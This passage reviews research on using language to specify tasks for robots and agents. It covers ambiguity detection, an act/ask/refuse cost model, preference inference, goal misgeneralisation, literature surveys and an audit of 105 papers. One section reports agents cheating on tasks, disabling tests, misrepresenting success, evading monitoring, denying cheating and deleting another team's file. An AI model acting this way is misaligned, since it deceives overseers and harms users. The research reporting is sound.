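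KnowNo receives the scene as a list of objects. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) introduces AmbResVLM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to work from the camera image instead. It detects whether the request is ambiguous, writes a question if necessary, interprets the reply and marks the right object in the image. A separate policy, trained on five demonstrations per task, then moves the arm. Average success across three tasks rose from 69.6% to 97.1%.

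About 22 of the 27.5 percentage points gained come from the quarter of trials in which the person wanted a different object from the one in the demonstrations, such as the yellow cup instead of the blue one. The baseline had no way to receive this information and succeeded in 10% of these trials, compared with 97% for AmbResVLM. This part of the gain has little to do with detecting ambiguity. In the other trials, the baseline succeeded 89% of the time.

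AmbResVLM was poor at detecting ambiguity. On images of real rooms, it flagged 78% of the ambiguous requests, but about half of the requests it flagged were unambiguous. A system that flagged every request would also be wrong about half the time, because half of the requests in the data were ambiguous. KnowNo did no better on the same data, even with a correct list of the objects.

### Act, ask or refuse

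For some requests, an agent should neither act nor ask a question. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) classifies instructions as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and assigns a penalty to every combination of instruction and response.

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The system estimates the probability of each condition and picks the response with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for clear, 0.04 for ambiguous, 0.03 for infeasible and 0.03 for unsafe. The expected loss is 5 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.03 + 20 × 0.03 = 0.89 for executing and 0.99 for asking, so the robot executes. If 0.02 of the probability moves from clear to unsafe, the expected loss rises to 1.29 for executing and 1.01 for asking, so the robot asks. An owner who worries more about accidents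 can raise the loss for executing in the unsafe condition above 20 without retraining the system.

To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. It then combines these answers using a formula fitted on 432 labelled household instructions. Derner tested it with three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the models. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.83 for simply asking the model what to do and 0.57 for a prompt that stated the costs.

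Simply asking the model led to only one unsafe execution in 852 decisions, so CATWAY's safety record is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Its lower penalty score must have come mainly from avoiding other mistakes. CATWAY executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the simple prompt, and it needs eleven model calls per decision. In kinds of robot work that it was not fitted on, it did not do significantly better than a rule based on KnowNo's prediction sets. All of these tests used written scene descriptions, with no robot.

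### Preferences behind a choice of words

A clarifying question settles one request, but an agent that works for the same person every day could also learn preferences that apply to later requests. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, infer such preferences from how people phrase ordinary requests. If a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also expensive, the customer may like JetBlue or like expensive flights. But the customer named the airline when they could have said "the expensive flight", which suggests that they care about the airline.

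Suppose both explanations are equally likely at first. If someone who cares about the airline would use its name 80% of the time, and someone who prefers expensive flights would do so 30% of the time, the airline explanation now has a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. The researchers' model of the speaker is:

p(u|θ,M) = α p_action(u|θ,M) + (1 − α) p_reward(u|θ)

Here u is the sentence, M is the set of flights on offer and θ lists how much the customer values each of eight features, such as price. The first term covers words chosen to get the best flight now, and the second covers words chosen to describe the customer's tastes in general. The weight α was 0.5. As in the example, the listener uses Bayes' rule to infer θ from the sentence.

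To test this, the researchers gave people made-up preferences and had them book flights through a partner, which produced 2,568 messages in 813 games. They then used the inferred preferences to choose among three new flights and checked how often the choice was the best one. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Evidence used | Best new flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the person meant | 52.8% |
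| Only how the person described preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Words were most useful early on. People kept mentioning the same few features they cared about most, while each new choice of flight gave some information about all eight features. Even the combined model did only about as well as a system that knew three of the eight values exactly and nothing about the rest.

An instruction may also contain words that don't express a preference. In "put the red cup on the shelf", "red" probably just identifies the cup, so it gives a robot little reason to conclude that its owner likes red things.

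### When to instruct and when to describe

People can also state a preference directly. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compare instructions, which name an action, with descriptions, which give the value of a feature. Their example is a guide advising a tourist who picks one mushroom from each patch of three. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour and pattern:

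- green +2, red 0, blue −2
- spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1

The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. If the tourist will visit H patches in total, the value of a sentence u is:

U(u) = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

U_present is the expected value of the mushroom the tourist picks from the first patch after hearing the sentence, and U_future is the average of that value over all possible patches. H measures autonomy, since a larger H means the tourist makes more choices without further advice.

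Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). The tourist knows only what they are told about mushrooms, picks whatever looks best and guesses when there is a tie. If told to take the spotted red one, the tourist gets 1 now. On a later patch, the instruction helps only if there is another spotted red mushroom, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the tourist guesses and gets −0.125 on average. The expected later reward is therefore ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−0.125) = 0.25. The other rows come from similar calculations.

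| What the guide says | First patch | Average patch | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | **0.73** | 0.85 |
| "Green is worth +2" | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.64 | **0.96** |

If the tourist visits only one patch, the instruction is best. If the tourist visits two, it is better to warn them about blue mushrooms, which helps both now and later. With four patches, the best sentence is about green mushrooms, even though the first patch has none.

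"Put the red cup on the shelf" is the better sentence to give the household robot when the speaker is standing next to the robot, but "chipped cups don't go on the shelf" is better if it will tidy up alone for the rest of the week.

People seem to adapt in this way. In an experiment, 96 of 99 participants used both kinds of sentence. Participants favoured instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more. A simulated listener that took their 2,772 sentences literally averaged 0.79 per later patch, out of a possible 1.75. One that also inferred how far ahead the speaker was thinking averaged 0.94, because it could identify which instructions reflected a general preference. However, participants chose their sentences from menus and the listener was given the meaning of every word, and a robot can't rely on either condition.

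### Understanding the request and pursuing something else

An agent may learn the wrong goal even if it receives the right reward for the right instruction throughout training, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, expertly avoiding the obstacles. The reward function was correct, but collecting the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

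In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher examples of arithmetic problems in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns. On problems with no unknowns, the model still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?". The examples were all correct, but they fitted both the intended rule, "ask for what you need", and "always ask before answering".

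An agent can receive a correct instruction and still pursue the wrong goal, because its response to the instruction depends on which goals earned reward in training. Suppose that in every practice session, the object named in the instruction was the last one left on the table. Following the instruction and clearing the table then always earned the same reward. A robot that learned to clear the table instead will put the red cup on the shelf when asked, and then take away a plate that someone is still eating from. More varied training makes such coincidences rarer, but it can't cover every variation.

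An agent may exploit errors in its reward model, or it may learn the wrong goal even though the reward is correct. These failures can look alike from the outside, and both can look like a misread instruction. For example, a robot that carries out its old task when given a new instruction may have learned the wrong goal, or it may never have learned what the words refer to.

The distinction is easier to draw for agents that can explain a task in words. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by a security company in December 2026, measures how often such agents cheat on ordinary computer tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%,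 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the rates vary so widely, cheating can't be an unavoidable result of giving agents tasks in words.

Some of what the tracker counts as cheating may be a failure to infer unstated limits. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may have known this was wrong or taken the request too literally.

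*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions, in some of which agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then did so anyway. Severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring each occurred in about 2% of sessions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when asked, so an agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence.

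These results come from software tasks. They don't show how often the same models would cheat when operating a robot, or whether the cheating comes from a faulty reward in training or a goal that generalised badly.

### Language compared with the alternatives

A person could also specify the task with a reward function, a demonstration or a gesture. Each leaves something different open.

| Task specification | What the person has to do | What it leaves open |
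|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Turn the goal into a measurable score | Everything the score omits |
| Demonstration | Perform the task, often many times | Which features of the performance mattered |
| Pointing | Mark an object or a place | What to do with it, and under what conditions |
| Sentence | Say what to do or what matters | Exact positions and whatever the speaker takes for granted |

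Pointing is better than words for picking out a place or one of many similar objects. In *Point What You Mean*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the robot model π0.5 to accept a box drawn on the camera image along with a short command such as "pick up". The model succeeded in 92.5% of trials on six real tasks, 60.1 percentage points more than a version that relied on detailed descriptions. The researchers chose tasks that are hard to describe, such as taking one particular bottle from among eight identical ones.

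Part of the gap arose because the robot couldn't use descriptions that were often good enough. General vision-language models found the right bottle from the description about 70% of the time, while the robot that received only text succeeded about 25% of the time. When the target was a spot on an empty table, however, even the best of these models failed. The box also had to come with a verb, and a gesture can't easily express "only if it's clean" or refer to a cup that isn't in the room.

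Demonstrations and other choices reveal trade-offs that people would struggle to put into words, as the flight bookings did. But several preferences can usually explain the same behaviour. A person who puts the red cup on the left end of the shelf may care about the left end or may just have been standing there. One extra sentence can settle which it is, while settling it by demonstration takes several more demonstrations. A reward function is more precise than a sentence and doesn't depend on wording, but few people can write one for the tasks in their kitchen.

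Words take little effort to produce, which matters most after something has gone wrong. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, argue that a first instruction often leaves out physical details the robot needs. In their system, a language model writes a program for the robot, and a person who sees the robot fail can correct it by saying something like "grasp the cup from the top". After up to five such corrections from an expert, the robot succeeded in 81% of 80 trials. The figure was 38% when a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead, so the expert's few words contained information that the model's corrections lacked.

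The system also stores what it learns from corrections. In a study with six people, the average number of corrections per trial fell from 4.67 to 0.83 when the system could reuse what it had learned from the same person on a similar task. Six people are too few for a precise estimate, but three of them needed no corrections.

Corrections and questions both depend on someone noticing that information is missing. If the kitchen has one red cup and one shelf, "put the red cup on the shelf" is unambiguous by Ding and colleagues' definition. KnowNo would probably find a single option and act on it. Neither method covers unstated conditions, such as not breaking the blue cup, because such conditions don't give the request another reading. The speaker can't list them all in advance and relies on the listener to know them.

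How much a short sentence specifies therefore depends on the listener as well as the words. A short request is safer with a general language model than with a policy trained only on demonstrations of moving cups. The owner can easily correct the robot if it leaves the cup on its side, but a correction comes too late if it has already broken the blue cup.

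## What do the surveys say about language as a way to specify tasks?

A single experiment usually tests a few robots on one set of sentences. Reviewers of the field can compare dozens or hundreds of systems, but they mostly have to rely on the tests other researchers chose to run.

### The field before large language models

When Luketina and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, most researchers used synthetic language, which a program generates from templates and a small vocabulary. The reviewers identified five trends:

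- More studies made language part of the task than used it as optional help.
- Agents learned from text about their own task more often than from general text.
- Only a handful of papers used free-form descriptions, such as those in a manual.
- Few papers used the structure of language to organise an agent's plans.
- Natural sentences were still not the standard in work on following instructions.

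They also objected that agents were trained and tested in closed worlds, with few objects and plenty of evidence for the meaning of each word. In ordinary language, a few words are very common and most are rare. In the simplest version of this pattern, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the 1,000th most common word occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. An agent trained on a few dozen template words never has to learn a rare word from only a few examples.

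Their strongest claim about wording was that agents "cannot generalize" to unseen synonyms and paraphrases without help from a language model or another task that teaches word meanings. For example, an agent trained on "fetch a stick" would not understand "grab a stick and come back". They argued for this claim but did not test it.

Later experiments mostly support the surveys' claims. In Hill, Mokrá and colleagues' tests with synonyms, BERT made a large difference. But the word "cannot" was too strong, since an agent without pre-training followed over half of people's own instructions after practising with typing errors. Luketina and colleagues were also right that pre-trained representations would help without solving the whole problem. The robot model π0.5 starts from a pre-trained vision-language model (VLM) and can still fail because of a single unfamiliar word.

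The table compares their other expectations with what happened.

| Expectation in 2019 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Researchers will make more use of pre-trained word and sentence representations | This happened quickly, and most language-conditioned robots now start from a VLM |
| Agents will ask a language model how to proceed, and learn faster as a result | SayCan used a language model this way in 2022, although its planner did not learn. Goals suggested by a language model did improve exploration in ELLM |
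| Learning analogies will be important for unseen instructions | There is little sign of this so far. SayCan, RT-2 and π0.5 do not train on explicit analogies |
| A fairly small set of instructions or descriptions could be enough to link words to an environment | Lynch and Sermanet's robot needed labels for only 0.1% of its recordings, but later robots still misread simple rewordings |
| Learning from ordinary documents will have the widest use | General text reached agents mainly through pre-training. Agents that read about a new environment still mostly play small games |
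| Language and reinforcement learning together will be useful in household robots | π0.5 has cleaned unfamiliar homes, but it learned mainly by imitation |

The complaint about closed worlds still applies to LIBERO, the usual benchmark for vision-language-action models (VLAs), because its standard test barely differs from the training tasks.

### What large language models added

Five years later, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, named four problems that they considered unsolved since the 2019 survey. Agents needed too much experience, generalised poorly and had trouble with natural language, and reward functions were hard to design. They sorted the ways a language model can help into four roles:

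- An information processor turns text or images into a form that the policy can use. For example, it can translate people's varied requests into one fixed task language, so the policy never has to cope with the variety.
- A reward designer scores behaviour or writes the code that does so.
- A decision-maker chooses actions or narrows down the options.
- A generator predicts what will happen in the environment, or explains a policy's behaviour to people.

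Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, group methods by whether the model serves as agent, planner or reward. They cover a selection of peer-reviewed work with models released since GPT-3 in June 2020. In their overview of 34 methods, they credit 15 with better generalisation but only 6 with better robustness of any kind.

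Neither scheme has a separate role for specifying the task. Cao and colleagues discuss requests partly under translation and partly under rewards, while Schoepp and colleagues discuss them under all three of their roles. Both groups focus more on how a language model can help an agent learn than on how faithfully a sentence conveys what the speaker wants. Their warnings are still relevant to the latter, because a mistake by the model can change the task the agent ends up doing.

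Both groups see grounding as unsolved. Cao and colleagues point out that a language model's general knowledge may not fit a particular environment, and the model can't investigate the environment by itself. They suggest giving it documents about the domain, training it on more varied examples, or adding value functions, as SayCan did. Schoepp and colleagues warn that value functions and other checks can introduce biases. The plan can also have a fixed format that suits the robot. In SayTap, the language model writes a pattern of ones and zeros for when each foot of a four-legged robot should touch the ground, and a learned policy follows the pattern. But such a format may not suit a new environment. Translating sensor readings into words and words back into movements also loses detail that precise control needs.

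Schoepp and colleagues illustrate bias with a language model that can work out the best strategy for rock-paper-scissors, playing each move equally often, but still favours rock. A biased model acts badly when it is the agent, sends exploration in the wrong direction when it is the planner, and trains the wrong behaviour when it provides the reward. Cao and colleagues add that most work on reducing bias concerns demographic, cultural and political beliefs, so researchers know little about biases specific to a task.

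Both surveys raise concerns about the amount of computation required, because an agent may have to query a large model at every step. Cao and colleagues propose shortening prompts, using models that activate only the parts needed, and reusing earlier computation. Schoepp and colleagues observe that researchers rarely analyse how much performance drops when the agent queries the model less often.

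A language model can also hallucinate, or present false information as true. Cao and colleagues warn that this can distort an agent's reading of its surroundings, and recommend estimating the model's uncertainty to identify unreliable answers. Schoepp and colleagues warn that rewards from language models may leave out critical details or depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. They still infer from the strong results of such rewards that natural language "effectively encodes and guides reward design". One of their main examples, Eureka, does not fully support this conclusion, because it also relied on a measure of success written by a person, so the task description did not have to specify the task alone.

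### Rewording, ambiguity and unfamiliar requests

In *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, Sa, Park and colleagues (2026) review 183 contributions on VLAs for drones and two-armed robots. They call "brittle instruction parsing" a persistent weakness because a slight rewording or a typing error can greatly reduce performance. They also say current VLAs cannot reliably detect ambiguous or contradictory commands.

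They also criticise the usual tests because most developers choose a small set of test instructions by hand, so their success rates may overestimate how well a robot would cope with requests from ordinary users. All the VLAs in the review were trained and evaluated only in English. Their VLMs learned from text in many languages, but nobody had tested whether this carries over to a robot's actions.

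Despite these criticisms, Sa and colleagues rate π0, π0.5, RT-2 and Hi Robot as "strong" at generalising to new instructions, and OpenVLA as "partial". They give no scores with these ratings, which may reflect how the models compare with one another on instructions chosen by their developers. π0.5 did much worse in Fang, Feng and colleagues' test of new instructions in familiar scenes.

Sa and colleagues compare three ways for a high-level planner to pass a subgoal to a low-level policy. A sentence is flexible but may be ambiguous. Code is precise but breaks easily, and an image of the goal is detailed but takes a lot of resources to produce. They think developers currently prefer sentences because these fit the VLMs the robots are built on.

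Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step Toward World Models*, find similar problems in models that predict what will happen when a robot follows an instruction. They prefer text to goal images because it is more abstract and people can combine words in new ways. But a request such as "put this near here" doesn't identify an object or a place. One remedy they describe is to add pointing gestures that identify both.

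According to Zhang and colleagues, world models are limited to instructions similar to those in their training data. To address this, some researchers train on more varied descriptions of videos. Others break each sentence into parts. A parser could divide "put the red cup on the shelf" into an action and a spatial relation, which the model can then combine with other familiar parts. Splitting a sentence this way can lose the connections between its parts, so a later method arranges them in a tree.

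### Which claims rest on experiments?

The reviewers agree that general language models bring useful knowledge but don't automatically connect it to a particular robot or room, and that wrong guidance from a model can affect what the agent does. They differ most clearly over instructions. Schoepp and colleagues are fairly optimistic about describing goals in words, while Sa and colleagues doubt that current robots could handle the requests people would actually make.

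Many of the surveys' warnings are judgements about the field, and the surveys contain no new experiments to test them. The table compares some of these warnings with the results of other researchers' experiments.

| Claim | Basis in the survey | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes in wording can make a VLA fail | Stated without a reference to an experiment | Watts and Cui found large effects from changing a single word |
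| Rewards from language models can depend heavily on wording | A judgement about the methods reviewed | Jeung, Yoon and colleagues found that rewording an instruction could turn a pass into a fail |
| Consulting a large model at every step is slow | A general argument | Tang and colleagues' robot-use agent took several seconds per move |
| VLAs cannot reliably detect ambiguous requests | A judgement | The evidence is indirect. Ding and colleagues found that existing general models did badly at this |
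| A language model's biases spread to the agent it guides | An argument, with rock-paper-scissors as an example | The example concerns the model's own choice of moves, not a policy trained on its advice |

The claims about wording and speed are well supported, although the reward experiment used models that score videos and didn't measure how wording affects reward code. The claims about bias are plausible but less well tested.

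The evidence for the proposed remedies also varies. KnowNo's tests show that a robot can use uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. Cao and colleagues suggest combining rewards from several language models, based on the general principle that averaging can cancel out individual models' errors. This would not help if all the models misunderstood an ambiguous request in the same way.

### An audit of 105 papers

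Guo and colleagues examined whether the evidence in each paper supports its claims about language. They began with five roles that language can have in a robot or other embodied agent. On average, a paper uses language in 2.7 of these roles.

| Role | What the language does | Example with the household robot | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Sets or revises the task | "Put the red cup on the shelf" | 21 |
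| Embodied representation | Makes information about the world or the robot available | "The red cup is behind the plate" | 76 |
| Action orchestration | Chooses and orders existing skills | "Find the cup, then pick it up" | 68 |
| Grounding regulation | Uses new evidence to change later behaviour | "The cup slipped, so grasp it lower" | 52 |
| Execution coupling | Feeds directly into the production of movement | Reward code, or words that condition the action model | 62 |

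Specification is the least common role by this count, partly because the definition is narrow. Nearly every robot in the corpus receives some kind of request, but the reviewers counted only language that sets or changes the goal of later behaviour.

They then checked each paper for five kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What the paper has to report | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable route | How the language reaches a part of the agent that uses it | 105 (100%) |
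| Targeted behavioural test | What the agent does when someone removes, replaces or alters the language in question | 97 (92.4%) |
| Embodied-constraint check | A comparison of the language with the actual scene, a simulator's state or a physical outcome | 76 (72.4%) |
| Closed-loop feedback | An observed outcome that leads to a change in a later action or attempt | 30 (28.6%) |
| Claim-relative isolation | A matched comparison that separates the language's role from the main alternative explanation | 85 (81.0%) |

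The first row is 100% because the reviewers included only papers with a traceable route. A paper counts towards a row if at least one of its claims has that row's kind of evidence, so a paper with four claims may have tested only one.

The 81.0% also includes papers that made a comparison but found only a small effect. RT-H qualifies because it compared phrases with numbered codes, but the best numbered version did almost as well as the phrases. A paper can therefore isolate the role of language and find that most of the benefit comes from something else.

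A high success rate is even weaker evidence of language understanding, because it depends on the whole robot. A new model may do better because it has more robot data, better vision or a better way of generating movements. Guo and colleagues cite CogACT, a VLA whose success rate changed substantially when its developers replaced the action module but kept the same VLM. Someone comparing only the complete robots might have attributed the gain to better language understanding.

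The same mistake can appear in a survey. As evidence for pre-trained language models, Cao and colleagues cite the 43.6% improvement that Li, Puig and colleagues reported on new household tasks, but that comparison did not separate the effect of pre-training from that of GPT-2's architecture.

Readable text can also be misleading. Statler, a system that keeps a written record of the world, may update the record after an attempted action without checking whether the action worked. If the robot tries to pick up a red cup and drops it, the record could still list the cup as being in the gripper.

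Guo and colleagues list 15 papers in which specification is the main role of language. Ten of them isolate the effect of language for at least one claim. The other five include papers on some of the best-known robot models. Guo and colleagues found only a traceable route for OpenVLA and GR00T N1, and a traceable route and a targeted test for π0. The original papers therefore leave open whether these models ignore their instructions.

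The audit has several limits. The reviewers' database search returned 1,478 papers, and they screened only the most cited tenth, which favours older work. They added others from their own reading and by following citations, so the percentages describe these 105 papers and not the whole field. One author led the coding and the team discussed difficult cases, but nobody independently coded the papers a second time, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree. The reviewers relied on published results without rerunning any experiments.

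They recommend testing specification by changing the task description while keeping the scene and the robot's abilities the same. The test by Fang, Feng and colleagues comes close to this.
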